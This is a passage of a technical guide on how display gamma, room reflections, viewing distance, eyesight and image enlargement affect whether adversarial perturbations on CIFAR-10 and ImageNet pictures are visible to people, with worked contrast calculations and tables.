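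| 0.25% (0.2 cd/m² on the reference screen) | 40% | 13.3% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 21% | 12.9% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 10.9% | 7.1% |

At 5%, which Stokes and colleagues thought typical of an office, the dark grey has the lowest contrast of the three and mid-grey the highest. Attacks that hide changes in shadows are therefore well concealed in a bright office, but on a good screen in a dark room, changes are most visible in the shadows.

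Reflected light also explains an apparent conflict with the formula in *GreedyFool*, which treats a change of 8 code values as invisible on black and visible on mid-grey. When reflections add light equal to 5% of white, stripes of 0 and 8 have a contrast of 2.4%, close to the lowest thresholds that Wuerger and colleagues found. On the reference screen, where black is 0.2 cd/m², the same stripes have a contrast of 33%.

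*ColorVideoVDP* estimates reflected light by multiplying the light falling on the screen, in lux, by the screen's reflectivity and dividing by π. It gives typical reflectivities of 0.01 to 0.05 for glossy screens and 0.005 to 0.015 for matt ones. *Adapting Pretrained Networks for Image Quality Assessment on High Dynamic Range Displays* (2024) gives values below 0.01 for common displays. In an office with 200 lux, a reflectivity of 0.01 adds 0.64 cd/m², or 0.8% of an 80 cd/m² white. A glossy screen at 0.05 adds 3.2 cd/m², or 4%. The formula assumes that the screen scatters light evenly, but a lamp or window mirrored in a glossy screen can add far more light in one spot and none elsewhere.

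The screen's black is not completely dark, and this lowers contrast just as a weak reflection does. The LCD panel in Wuerger and colleagues' apparatus had a contrast ratio of 1,000 to 1, so black was a thousandth as bright as white. That alone lowers the contrast around a pixel value of 16 from 58% to 49%.

### Screen brightness

In a dark room, the backlight setting changes visibility only through the eye's sensitivity, because it does not affect contrast. Raising white from 80 to 320 cd/m² raises mid-grey from 17 to 69 cd/m² and lowers Wuerger and colleagues' thresholds there by only about 6%. Dimming has a larger effect. On a phone dimmed to a white of 5 cd/m² at night, mid-grey is about 1.1 cd/m², and the threshold is roughly 50% higher than on the 80 cd/m² screen.

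Dimming reduces the visibility of fine patterns more than that of broad ones. Wuerger and colleagues found that, in the dim range, the slope of threshold against light steepened from 0.31 for the broadest stripes to 0.45 for the finest. *Internal noise sources limiting contrast sensitivity* tested four observers and also found that sensitivity improved with luminance before levelling off.

In a lit room, a brighter screen also raises the contrast itself, because the reflections do not get brighter with it. On a screen with a reflectivity of 0.01 in a 200-lux office, the stripes around pixel value 16 have a contrast of 24% when white is 80 cd/m² and 43% when it is 320 cd/m². Lilley (2018), in the W3C note *sRGB doesn't really use 80 cd/m^2 white luminance*, pointed out that real screens are typically brighter than the standard, often by a lot, and gave 160 cd/m² as an example. Calculations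 for the reference screen may therefore understate how visible perturbations are in dark areas.

The "brightness" setting controls the backlight on some displays, but on cathode-ray monitors it shifted the black level. Stokes and colleagues attribute most of the variation between monitors to this control and the contrast control. A black level that is too high reduces contrast in the shadows, as room light does. If the level is too low, the monitor shows the darkest code values as black, so a perturbation there produces no light.

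Visibility is harder to predict in a dark area of a bright picture than on a dark screen. Wuerger and colleagues tested observers who had fully adapted to one uniform background. At each point in a picture, the eye adapts mostly to the light within about half a degree, but light from nearby bright areas also scatters inside the eye and washes out the shadows. *ColorVideoVDP* does not model this scatter.

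### High dynamic range and picture modes

High-dynamic-range (HDR) screens can show highlights far brighter than ordinary white. Many HDR files use the PQ (perceptual quantizer) curve, which assigns each code value a fixed luminance instead of a share of the screen's white. *CSS Color HDR Module Level 1* lists a PQ white of 203 cd/m² and a peak of 10,000 cd/m². Because PQ covers such a wide range, each step is a bigger jump in luminance. Near the middle of the scale, adding and subtracting 8/255 in a PQ file gives luminances of about 128 and 68 cd/m², a contrast of 30%, compared with 13.5% for the same budget in an sRGB file. A perturbation budget for HDR pictures is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also names the curve.

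Almost all test pictures for classifiers are ordinary 8-bit files. When a computer shows one in HDR mode, it must set the brightness of the file's white. If the system keeps the sRGB curve and only scales it, the contrast of the test pattern stays the same. The screen may then compress the result to fit its own range, a step called tone mapping. *ColorVideoVDP* does not model tone mapping because it varies between displays.

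Picture modes such as "vivid" or "cinema" can change the curve in ways that manufacturers seldom publish. One mode can make a perturbation easier to see in the midtones and erase it in very light or dark areas. Suppose a mode moves every code value 50% further from mid-grey (128). The stripes of 120 and 136 become 116 and 140, and their contrast rises from 13.5% to 20%. The stripes around 240 would have to become 284 and 308, but both exceed 255, so the screen shows plain white. The stripes around 16 become plain black in the same way.

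Some modes also adjust to the picture, for instance by dimming the backlight for dark scenes. The curve then depends on what else is on the screen, so measurements of grey patches no longer predict how a photograph will look. Anyone judging a perturbation should turn these modes off, along with automatic brightness and night modes that reduce blue light.

### Colour

The three colours of a pixel contribute unequally to its luminance. After the sRGB formula has converted each code value separately, the total is

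L = 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue

For greys, the three values are equal and the weights add up to 1, so the calculations above didn't need the weights. If an attack changes one colour of the test pattern by ±8 and leaves the other two at 128, the luminance contrast is 9.6% for green, 2.9% for red and 1.0% for blue. If red and green both change by ±8 but in opposite directions, the contrast is 6.8%.

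In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) use this to hide larger changes. Their attack minimises a measure of perceived colour difference instead of the change in code values. As an illustration, they added random noise of up to 15 code values either way to a patch of vivid green with code values of 15, 240 and 15. The noise is visible in the green channel, but they call the same noise imperceptible in the blue channel.

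The weights explain only part of this, because the noise also falls on different parts of the curve. Green has about 10 times the weight of blue. Raising green from 225 to 255 also adds about 19 times as much light, relative to the colour's maximum, as raising blue from 0 to 30. Multiplying the two factors, the noise in green can change the luminance by up to about 190 times as much as the noise in blue. On a mid-grey patch, where both colours sit at the same point on the curve, the factor would be only about 10.

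A perturbation with low luminance contrast can still be visible, because people also see differences in hue. Wuerger and colleagues found that sensitivity to red-green and yellow-violet patterns was highest for the broadest stripes in their initial tests and fell as the stripes got finer. Fine coloured speckle therefore tends to disappear early, while broad coloured blotches can stay visible with hardly any change in luminance.

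### Measuring a screen

The most direct method is to measure the luminances with a light meter. A spot luminance meter or spectroradiometer aimed from the viewer's position measures both the screen's own light and the room light it reflects. Wuerger and colleagues used spectroradiometers. Colorimeters that rest against the screen are cheaper, but they block the room light and measure only the screen's own light. IEC (2020) specifies laboratory methods for measuring screens under indoor and outdoor light.

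After the screen has warmed up, with its automatic features off, the person measuring fills a large area with one grey at a time and notes the luminance. For the three examples here, the useful code values are 0, 8, 24, 120, 136, 232, 248 and 255. The contrast then follows directly from each pair, with no assumption about gamma. To predict other greys, about a dozen readings spread from black to white allow a fit of this equation:

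L = (white − black) × V^γ + black + reflection

Here white and black are the luminances the screen itself emits, so the reading at code value 0 includes black and the reflection. Switching the screen off and measuring again from the same place gives the reflection alone.

Measuring large patches does not show whether the screen reproduces one-pixel stripes correctly, because sharpening or scaling may alter the stripes. A simple check is to measure the test pattern with a meter that covers many stripes at once. It should read the average of the two plain patches, which is 17.4 cd/m² for an 80 cd/m² white in a dark room. A different reading means that something between the image file and the screen has changed the stripes. A matching reading does not rule out blur, which can spread light between neighbouring stripes without changing the total.

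A viewer can also estimate gamma without a meter by comparing a plain grey patch with an adjacent block of alternating black and white rows. From a distance at which the rows blend, the viewer adjusts the grey's code value until the two look equally bright. The block emits half the light of solid white, so the matching grey does too. A match at 186 means a gamma of 2.2, at 174 a gamma of 1.8 and at 191 a gamma of 2.4. The sRGB formula puts the match at about 188, so a viewer cannot reliably distinguish sRGB from a 2.2 power law this way.

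When the screen can't be measured, as in an online experiment, the sRGB formula is a sensible starting point, with a white of 80 to 160 cd/m² and a reflectivity of 0.01 in a room of 200 lux. A range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure. If gamma varies from 2.0 to 2.4 and reflections from zero to 5% of white, the contrast of the test pattern is between about 10% and 15% at mid-grey, but anywhere from 3% to 87% around a pixel value of 16. Predictions made without a meter are therefore fairly safe for midtones but close to guesses for deep shadows.

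## Convert pixels to visual angle

Moving back from the screen leaves the test pattern's contrast at about 13.5% but makes its stripes look finer. On an ordinary desktop monitor, the stripes become too fine to see at a viewing distance somewhere between 0.75 m and a little over 1 m.

### Screen pixels per degree

Suppose a viewer looks straight at a screen from a distance d. One degree of the field of view, half a degree on each side of the line of sight, covers a strip of screen 2d × tan(0.5°) wide. Dividing that by the pixel spacing p, the distance from the centre of one screen pixel to the centre of the next, gives

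screen pixels per degree = 2d × tan(0.5°) / p

with d and p in the same unit. Since tan(0.5°) is 0.00873, the strip is always about 1.75% as wide as the viewing distance.

A monitor with 96 dots per inch has a pixel spacing of 25.4/96, or 0.265 mm. At 60 cm, one degree covers 10.47 mm, or 39.6 screen pixels. One degree covers 19.8 pixels at 30 cm and 79.2 at 120 cm. If the software shows one image pixel per screen pixel, the test pattern has half as many cycles per degree as pixels per degree, or about 10 at 30 cm, 20 at 60 cm and 40 at 120 cm.

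In *Resolution Limit of the Eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024) calculate the angle of a single pixel and invert it, which also gives 39.6 pixels per degree. They point out that this value holds for the centre of the screen and changes towards the edges, which are further away and seen at a slant. For a viewer 60 cm from the monitor, a point 25 cm to the side has about 17% more screen pixels per degree horizontally than the point straight ahead.

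Software often reports 96 dots per inch regardless of the monitor's actual density, so it is safer to calculate the pixel spacing by dividing the measured width of the lit area by the number of screen pixels across it. For example, a 24-inch monitor with a lit area 53.1 cm wide and 1,920 screen pixels across has a pixel spacing of 0.277 mm, or 92 dots per inch.

Some experimenters give the viewing distance as a multiple of the picture's height. The pixel spacing isn't needed then, because a picture that is N image pixels tall and seen from k times its height has about 0.0175 × k × N image pixels per degree. A picture 224 pixels tall, seen from seven times its height, has about 27 pixels per degree, which puts the test pattern at nearly 14 cycles per degree.

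### The contrast needed at each distance

Fine stripes are hard to see mainly because the eye's optics blur them. Some light from each bright stripe spreads into the neighbouring dark stripe on the retina, so the stripes have less contrast there than on the screen, and finer stripes lose more contrast than coarse ones.

*castleCSF*, the model of contrast sensitivity that the previous section used for the effect of luminance, combines measurements from 18 studies. For a still, grey pattern that the viewer looks at directly, its equations reduce to a short calculation. At a mean luminance of 17.4 cd/m², which is what the test pattern has on a screen with an 80 cd/m² white, the sensitivity S to stripes finer than about 1 cycle per degree is

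S = 53.6 × A × 10^(−(log₁₀(f/1.11))²)

A = f × √(c / (1 + c/a)), where c = 157.1 / (1 + (f/0.702)²)

Here f is the number of cycles per degree, a is the area of the pattern in square degrees, and c is the critical area. Enlarging a pattern well beyond the critical area hardly makes it easier to see. The numbers 53.6 and 1.11 depend on the luminance.

For a round patch with a radius of 2 degrees, the area a is 12.6 square degrees. At 20 cycles per degree, c is 0.193 and A is 8.73. The last factor in the first equation is 0.0266, so S is about 12.5 and the threshold contrast, 1/S, is 8.0%.

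The table gives thresholds for the same patch at two screen brightnesses. The last column gives the viewing distance at which the test pattern is that fine on the 96-dots-per-inch monitor.

| Cycles per degree | Threshold, white at 80 cd/m² | Threshold, white at 320 cd/m² | Distance for the test pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3 cm |
| 2 | 0.40% | 0.35% | 6 cm |
| 5 | 0.64% | 0.45% | 15 cm |
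| 10 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 30 cm |
| 20 | 8.0% | 4.2% | 60 cm |
| 30 | 24% | 11% | 90 cm |
| 40 | 56% | 25% | 120 cm |

On the dimmer screen, the test pattern's 13.5% contrast is 7.5 times the threshold at 30 cm, 1.7 times at 60 cm and a quarter of the threshold at 120 cm. The pattern is therefore easy to see from close up, fairly faint from a normal sitting position and invisible from across a desk. Its contrast equals the threshold at about 24 cycles per degree, or 74 cm, on the dimmer screen and at 32 cycles per degree, or 97 cm, on the brighter one.

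Both distances are slightly too short, because the model is based mostly on data from stripes that shade smoothly from light to dark, while pixels have hard edges. A hard-edged pattern is a sum of smooth waves, and the strongest wave has 4/π (about 1.27) times the contrast of the whole pattern. The other waves are at least three times as fine, so they become invisible first as the viewer moves back. For the test pattern, the strongest wave has a contrast of about 17%, which moves the crossing to 81 cm on the dimmer screen and 106 cm on the brighter one.

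Near the crossing, small changes in distance matter a lot. Leaning back from 60 to 66 cm raises the number of cycles per degree by a tenth but raises the threshold on the dimmer screen by more than a quarter, from 8.0% to 10.2%. By comparison, the pattern's contrast varies only from about 10% to 15% across the whole plausible range of gamma and room light.

Pattern size makes little difference when the stripes are this fine. A 32-pixel thumbnail at its original size covers only 0.8 degrees at 60 cm, and its contrast threshold at 20 cycles per degree is 9.1%, compared with 8.0% for the large patch. Size matters more for broad stripes because the eye sums their signal over a larger area. At 5 cycles per degree, the thumbnail needs about twice as much contrast as the large patch.

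#### How far to trust these thresholds

The typical error of *castleCSF* is 3.59 decibels, a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which could put the crossing on the dimmer screen anywhere from 70 to 94 cm. Part of this error comes from differences between laboratories. According to the University of Cambridge's *castleCSF fitting report*, the fit adjusted the sensitivities of individual studies by factors of 0.57 to 1.60.

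Older contrast sensitivity models have errors similar to or larger than castleCSF's. University of Cambridge's *CSF models as functions of spatial frequency, luminance and area* compares several models on measurements that weren't used to fit them. The error was 2.8 decibels for castleCSF, 2.7 for one of its direct predecessors, 3.5 for a widely used model that Barten published in 1999, and 5.4 for the sensitivity curve in Daly's 1992 visible differences predictor.

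More seriously, the grey stripes in the 18 studies were no finer than about 32 cycles per degree, so the thresholds at 40 cycles per degree are extrapolated. A newer experiment suggests they are too low.

### The finest stripes people can see

The fineness of a pattern is hard to vary smoothly on a screen. Stripes can be one, two or three pixels wide, but any width in between requires resampling, which alters the pattern. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, avoided resampling by moving the screen. They mounted a 27-inch 4K monitor on a motorised 1.6-metre track and varied its distance from the viewer between 110 and 270 cm.

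Eighteen observers aged 13 to 46 (mean 25.5) took part in a dark room. Each trial had two half-second intervals, one showing stripes and the other a plain field, and the observer had to pick the one with stripes. A computer used the answers to choose the next resolution, converging on the finest stripes each person could detect. The black-and-white stripes had luminances of 191 and 8.67 cd/m², a Michelson contrast of 91%.

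The resulting limits were 94 screen pixels per degree (47 cycles per degree) for black-and-white stripes, 89 for red-green and 53 for yellow-violet. On the 96-dots-per-inch monitor, the viewer reaches these limits at about 142, 135 and 80 cm, respectively.

The 2024 version of the paper also gives the spread between observers and the limits away from the centre of gaze, all in screen pixels per degree:

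| Stripes | Median, looking directly | Range for 95% of observers | Median, 10° off-centre | Median, 20° off-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-white | 94 | 77–117 | 41 | 21 |
| Red-green | 89 | 67–100 | 18 | 7 |
| Yellow-violet | 50 | 35–71 | 12 | 4 |

The published 53 for yellow-violet is closer to the mean, which was 54, than to the median.

The red-green limit of 89 pixels per degree, or more than 44 cycles per degree, is surprisingly high. *castleCSF* cites a 1985 estimate by Mullen that people stop seeing pure red-green stripes at about 12 cycles per degree. The likely reason for the difference is that a red and a green matched in luminance for an average eye differ slightly for most individuals, so they can detect the stripes by lightness. Ashraf and colleagues deliberately did not correct for this because they wanted figures that apply to the general population. Their limit is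 more useful for adversarial perturbations because these also carry some luminance contrast.

#### Why the limit is an upper bound

At 94 pixels per degree, the threshold reaches 91%, nearly the highest contrast a screen can produce. Thresholds rise steadily as stripes get finer, so a weaker pattern becomes invisible while its stripes are still broader. The test pattern has a contrast of only 13.5%, so it disappears well before 142 cm, the viewing distance that gives 94 pixels per degree.

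Beyond 142 cm, a typical viewer with good eyesight can't see one-pixel stripes on this monitor, whatever the perturbation budget or display gamma. For the sharpest-eyed observers, the distance is about 180 cm.

To estimate thresholds between the extremes, Ashraf and colleagues fitted a curve to their results. For black-and-white stripes it is

log₁₀ S = 2.135 − 0.0439 × f × (1 + 0.160 × e)

where e is the number of degrees between the stripes and the centre of gaze. With e at zero, the thresholds are 2.0% at 10 cycles per degree, 5.5% at 20 and 42% at 40. The test pattern crosses at 29 cycles per degree, or 87 cm. No correction for hard edges is necessary, because the experiment itself used hard-edged stripes.

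These thresholds are for a mean luminance of 100 cd/m², which the test pattern would reach only on a screen with a white of about 460 cd/m². At that mean luminance, and with the correction for hard edges, castleCSF gives a crossing at 112 cm. Both estimates have weaknesses. Ashraf and colleagues tested only one contrast for each colour pair, which isn't enough to determine both the height and the slope of the curve. The thresholds for weak stripes therefore depend on the straight-line form they took from Watson's (2018) model. castleCSF includes many measurements at low contrast but few for very fine stripes. When extended to the black-and-white stripes of the sliding-screen experiment, it gives a limit of nearly 140 pixels per degree, far above the measured 94.

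Both approaches predict that the test pattern is visible at 30 and 60 cm and invisible at 120 cm. They differ only on where between 60 and 120 cm it disappears, so claiming that it is invisible at a distance in that range would need a test with observers.

### Why coarse patterns last longer

Suppose the stripes of the test pattern are eight image pixels wide instead of one, with the same two code values. At 120 cm the pattern has about 5 cycles per degree, where the contrast threshold on the dimmer screen is 0.64%. Its contrast is 21 times that threshold, so the wider stripes are still visible at a distance where the one-pixel stripes are not. They have to be eight times as far away to look as fine as the one-pixel stripes, so they disappear at about 6 metres.

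On flat mid-grey, broad stripes remain visible at 120 cm even with a budget of 1/255. A change of one code value in each direction gives them a contrast of 1.7%, more than twice the threshold. They can therefore be visible at a distance where a different pattern with a budget of 8/255 is not.

Even random speckle has some coarse structure. If every pixel of a grey image independently moves up or down by 8 code values, the average of an 8 by 8 pixel block typically differs from the original grey by about 1 code value, since 8/√64 = 1. From far enough away, the eye averages out the individual dots, but the differences between blocks remain as faint mottling. Thresholds for regular stripes don't apply exactly to irregular blotches, but a difference of 1 code value at this width is large enough that a viewer might notice it.

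When neighbouring pixels blur together at a distance, an attack that shifts them in the same direction stays more visible than random speckle. To measure this, a researcher can convert the original and attacked images to luminance, subtract one from the other, and average the difference over blocks of increasing size. If the difference shrinks quickly as the blocks grow, most of the perturbation will disappear when the viewer moves a step or two back from the desk.

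Sensitivity also falls towards the coarse end of the curve, so stepping back can make very broad patterns easier to see. *Beauty and the beholder* reports an average peak near 4 cycles per degree, with individual peaks between 2 and 6. For the large patch and the dimmer screen in the table, the peak is nearer 2. The threshold for stripes 32 image pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture falls slightly, from about 0.8% at 30 cm to about 0.6% at 120 cm. Someone checking an image for perturbations should therefore look at it from several distances, not only from close up.

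### Differences in eyesight

An eye-test score of 20/20 means that a person reads at 20 feet what someone with standard vision reads at 20 feet. The strokes of the smallest letters that person can read are one sixtieth of a degree wide, so people often equate 20/20 with 60 pixels per degree. Ashraf and colleagues convert other scores in proportion, with 30 pixels per degree for 20/40 and 120 for 20/10.

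They also explain why 60 pixels per degree is too low a limit for screens. Snellen based his eye chart on Helmholtz's measurement of one sixtieth of a degree. But that measurement covered a whole cycle of a wire grating (one wire and one gap), and Snellen applied it to a single stroke of a letter. Young people with healthy eyes also usually see better than 20/20.

A person who can resolve half as much detail has to view the pattern from about half the distance. For someone with 20/40 vision and no glasses, the crossing on the dimmer screen would move from about 81 cm to about 40 cm, and the test pattern would be invisible from a normal sitting position. People with good sight differ less. If their limits for weak stripes vary in the same proportion as the range of 77 to 117 pixels per degree, the crossing lies between 66 and 101 cm.

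An eye test is a poor substitute for measuring the threshold directly. The same observers also read letter charts from 2.7 metres, and their scores for black-and-white letters did not correlate significantly with the finest black-and-white stripes they could see. The paper suggests that familiarity helps people recognise letters they can't fully resolve. Scores for coloured letters did correlate with the finest coloured stripes they could see.

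Sensitivity also declines with age, which *castleCSF* attributes mostly to the optics of the eye, as the lens becomes less clear and the pupil opens less in dim light. The observers in the sliding-screen experiment were 25.5 years old on average, so they probably saw finer detail than typical office workers would. Covering one eye also reduces sensitivity. If both eyes are equally good, the threshold for one eye is √2 times as high as for two. At 60 cm on the dimmer screen, this raises the threshold from 8.0% to 11.3%, so the test pattern would be only just visible.

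### Looking to one side

The thresholds so far apply to stripes that the viewer looks at directly. Only the centre of the retina resolves fine detail, because the light-sensitive cells are packed most densely there. In the sliding-screen experiment, at 10 degrees from the centre of gaze, the limit for black-and-white stripes dropped by a factor of 2.3 and the limits for coloured stripes dropped by a factor of nearly 5.

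On a monitor 60 cm away, 10 degrees from the point of gaze is about 10.6 cm. The median resolution limit there is 41 pixels per degree and the monitor shows 40, so even black-and-white stripes at nearly full contrast are barely visible. The test pattern is far too faint to see there, although the same viewer would notice it when looking straight at it.

A 224-pixel picture at its original size is 5.7 degrees wide at 60 cm, so its left and right edges are 2.8 degrees from the middle. According to the curve fitted by Ashraf and colleagues, the threshold for the test pattern rises from 5.4% in the middle to about 13.5% at those edges. A viewer who keeps looking at the middle would see the stripes fade out towards the sides.

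With enough time, viewers look directly at each part of the picture. If the picture appears too briefly for an eye movement, they can miss a perturbation near the edge even though its contrast is well above the threshold for direct viewing.

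## Account for enlargement on screen: CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most of the distances in the previous section assume that each image pixel fills one screen pixel. People usually enlarge CIFAR-10 images for papers, web pages and experiments, because a 32-pixel picture at its original size is only 8.5 mm wide on the 96-dots-per-inch monitor. Enlargement makes every perturbation coarser without making it larger in code values. At a desk, enlargement affects visibility much more than the choice between 4/255 and 8/255.

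### Two pictures on the same monitor

From 60 cm on this monitor, a 224-pixel ImageNet picture at its original size has about 40 image pixels per degree, so one-pixel stripes in it have about 20 cycles per degree. If software enlarges a CIFAR-10 picture from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 screen pixels, each image pixel covers an 8-by-8 block, and the picture has about 5 image pixels per degree. Its one-pixel stripes then have about 2.5 cycles per degree, close to where human contrast sensitivity peaks.

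The table applies the test pattern to each picture at its dataset's usual budget. The contrast values are for the strongest sine-wave component of the stripes, and the thresholds come from the *castleCSF* equations for a screen with a white level of 80 cd/m².

| Picture on screen | Width | Finest stripes (cycles per degree) | Budget | Contrast | Threshold | Contrast ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
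| ImageNet, original size | 5.9 cm | 20 | 4/255 | 8.6% | 8.0% | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, original size | 0.8 cm | 20 | 8/255 | 17% | 9.1% | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, enlarged eightfold | 6.8 cm | 2.5 | 8/255 | 17% | 0.40% | 43 |

The ImageNet stripes are so close to their visibility threshold that the model's typical error, a factor of 1.5, could put them on either side of it. The stripes in the enlarged CIFAR-10 picture are clearly visible even allowing for that error. The two ratios differ by a factor of about 40, because the larger budget contributes a factor of 2 and the coarser pattern a factor of 20.

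In the enlarged picture, even stripes one code value above and below mid-grey have roughly five times the threshold contrast, so at this size and distance no whole-number budget guarantees that every permitted pattern is invisible on flat grey. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) attacks CIFAR-10 networks with changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3 code values, and describes this as invisible to humans. Its perturbations may be invisible on ordinary photographs, but the budget alone doesn't ensure it.

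### Why real perturbations differ less than the stripes

The factor of 40 applies to one-pixel stripes on flat grey, and it measures how far a pattern is above its threshold. Once patterns are easy to see, people judge their strength more by the contrast itself, so the CIFAR-10 stripes wouldn't look 40 times as strong.

Real perturbations also contain coarse patterns. If every pixel of a grey ImageNet picture moves up or down by 4 code values at random, the average over an 8-by-8 block typically moves by 4/8, or 0.5 code values. In the enlarged CIFAR-10 picture, a block of the same size is a single image pixel, which moves by the full 8 code values. At this scale, the CIFAR-10 speckle is 16 times as strong as the ImageNet speckle. If an attack on ImageNet shifts neighbouring pixels together, the gap is smaller still.

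*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) reports that the mix of coarse and fine patterns in adversarial perturbations depends on the dataset, with large differences between CIFAR-10 and datasets derived from ImageNet. It rejects the common idea that these perturbations are simply fine noise. In filtering experiments reported in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the fine part of a perturbation did more damage on CIFAR-10, while the coarse part did more on Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 pictures are the same size as CIFAR-10's, so picture size can't be the whole explanation. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary network's perturbations at 4/255 on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than those of its CIFAR-10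 counterpart at 8/255.

In these studies, "high" and "low" frequency are relative to the pixel grid, so the same label can describe stripes of different widths on a screen. The finest stripes in the enlarged CIFAR-10 picture are as wide as eight-pixel stripes in the ImageNet picture. A low-frequency perturbation on ImageNet can therefore look about as coarse as a high-frequency one on CIFAR-10, and be just as easy to see from a desk.

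Enlargement may also hide changes. Copying pixels turns each one into a visible square, and the steps between squares have the same spacing as the finest perturbation. If neighbouring squares in a dog's fur already differ by 40 code values, a viewer may not notice when some differ by 30 or 50. This masking is weak in a smooth sky, where neighbouring squares are nearly equal. A viewer without the original may also mistake the added unevenness for an effect of low resolution.

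### Enlargement methods

Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies each image pixel into a block. Linear interpolation (called bilinear in two dimensions) fills the space between pixel centres with values along a straight line. Bicubic interpolation fits a smooth curve through four neighbouring pixels along each axis.

For the test pattern, let A be the change in code values, here 8, and let x be the distance from the centre of a light stripe, in image pixels. The next dark stripe has its centre at x = 1, and a full cycle is 2 pixels long. If g(x) is the difference from mid-grey after enlargement, the amplitude of the main wave is

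b = 2 ∫₀¹ g(x) cos(πx) dx

With nearest-neighbour copying, g is A from x = 0 to ½ and −A from x = ½ to 1. Each half contributes A/π to the integral, so b = 4A/π, or about 1.27A.

With linear interpolation, g falls steadily from A to −A, so g(x) = A(1 − 2x). From 0 to 1, cos(πx) integrates to zero and x cos(πx) integrates to −2/π², so b = 8A/π², or about 0.81A.

Bicubic interpolation has a parameter that programs set differently, usually to −0.5 or −0.75. For alternating stripes, the terms containing this parameter cancel, leaving g(x) = A(1 − 6x² + 4x³). The integral gives b = 96A/π⁴, or 0.99A.

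These factors apply to contrast as well as code values, because the sRGB curve is almost straight over such a small range around mid-grey. The last column of the table gives the estimated distance at which a viewer can no longer see the test pattern when it is enlarged eightfold.

| Method | Main wave | Contrast | Contrast ÷ threshold at 60 cm | Disappears at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1.27A | 17% | 43 | 6.5 m |
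| Bicubic | 0.99A | 13% | 33 | 5.9 m |
| Linear | 0.81A | 11% | 27 | 5.5 m |

At a desk, the stripes are far above the threshold with all three methods. The choice of method matters more near the threshold, such as when the enlargement is small or the viewer is far away, because it can change the contrast by more than half.

The methods also make the stripes look different. In an eightfold linear enlargement, the stripes look like soft waves. The screen pixels across a light stripe are 1, 3, 5, 7, 7, 5, 3 and 1 code values above mid-grey, so none reaches the original 8. Nearest-neighbour stripes have sharp edges, which come from finer waves added to the main one. The strongest of these, at 7.4 cycles per degree, has a contrast of about 5.7%, which is a third of the main wave's contrast but still five times the visibility threshold at that frequency.

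If the pattern is a checkerboard instead of stripes, the software interpolates it in both directions, so each factor applies twice. The main wave then has an amplitude of 1.62A with nearest-neighbour copying, 0.97A with bicubic interpolation and 0.66A with linear interpolation.

In a photograph, it's harder to say which enlargement method hides a perturbation best. Linear interpolation weakens the perturbation, but it also removes the hard edges between blocks of enlarged pixels, which might have masked it. A paper that shows enlarged pictures should therefore name the method used.

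### Shrinking

When software shrinks a picture to 1/k of its width by averaging, each new pixel is the mean of k × k old ones. Suppose the changes to the old pixels are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. Averaging k² of them divides the variance by k², so the standard deviation falls to σ/k. Random changes of ±8 have a standard deviation of 8, which falls to 4 at half width and 2 at quarter width.

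When an image is shrunk, pixel changes that aren't independent of each other can weaken much faster than independent ones, or not at all. Halving the test pattern by averaging puts one light and one dark column into each new pixel, so the stripes disappear. A perturbation that brightens a whole region by 8 stays at 8 however much the image shrinks.

Some software shrinks images by skipping pixels instead of averaging them. If it keeps every second column of the test pattern, the result is a flat grey, either 136 from the light columns or 120 from the dark ones. The stripes are gone, but every pixel still differs from the original by 8.

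Resized pixel values also have to be rounded to whole numbers. If a flat mid-grey image with random changes of ±1 is shrunk to a quarter of its width and height, the standard deviation of the changes falls to 0.25, and rounding returns more than nine in ten pixels to their original value.

Paper figures often shrink ImageNet pictures and enlarge CIFAR-10 ones. Suppose a paper prints both 2 cm wide, and a reader opens the PDF at 100% zoom on the 96-dots-per-inch monitor. Each picture is about 76 screen pixels wide. Shrinking the ImageNet picture by a factor of three reduces random changes of ±4 to a spread of only 1.3. The CIFAR-10 picture is enlarged by a factor of 2.4, and its changes are still about ±8. A row of clean-looking ImageNet thumbnails is therefore weak evidence that the perturbations are invisible at full size. Zooming in to 300% restores the lost detail if the PDF contains the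 full picture, but the publisher's software may have shrunk or compressed it.

### Browsers, PDF viewers and phones

Browsers often enlarge images automatically. Web pages give sizes in CSS pixels, which browsers convert to screen pixels. On an ordinary monitor at 100% zoom, one CSS pixel is one screen pixel wide. On high-density laptops and phones, it is often two or three screen pixels wide, so that text stays readable. The table shows the effect on a 224-pixel picture on the 96-dots-per-inch monitor at 60 cm and on a phone with 460 screen pixels per inch at 30 cm.

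| Display | Screen pixels per image pixel | Image pixels per degree | Finest stripes (cycles per degree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, original size | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Monitor, system scaling at 150% | 1.5 | 26 | 13 |
| Monitor, browser zoom at 200% | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Phone, original size | 1 | 95 | 47 |
| Phone, browser with three screen pixels per CSS pixel | 3 | 32 | 16 |
| Phone, picture fitted to a screen 1,170 pixels wide | 5.2 | 18 | 9 |

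At its original size on the phone, the test pattern is invisible, because 95 pixels per degree is about the limit for a typical viewer even at almost full contrast. The browser enlarges the pattern threefold, which lowers the stripes to 16 cycles per degree, where the contrast threshold is about 4.6%. With linear interpolation, the stripes have 11% contrast, more than twice the threshold. A phone's small pixels therefore don't make a perturbation invisible if the software enlarges the picture to compensate.

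Fractional scaling can also distort the pattern. At 150% with nearest-neighbour copying, two image pixels fill three screen pixels, so the light stripes might become two pixels wide while the dark ones stay at one. The average then rises by about 2.7 code values, and the whole area looks slightly lighter. Browsers usually interpolate smoothly unless the page specifies hard-edged pixels, and PDF viewers vary.

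Dividing the picture's width in a screenshot by its width in the file usually gives the enlargement, in screen pixels per image pixel. A screenshot doesn't capture scaling inside the monitor, which occurs when the computer sends fewer pixels than the panel has.

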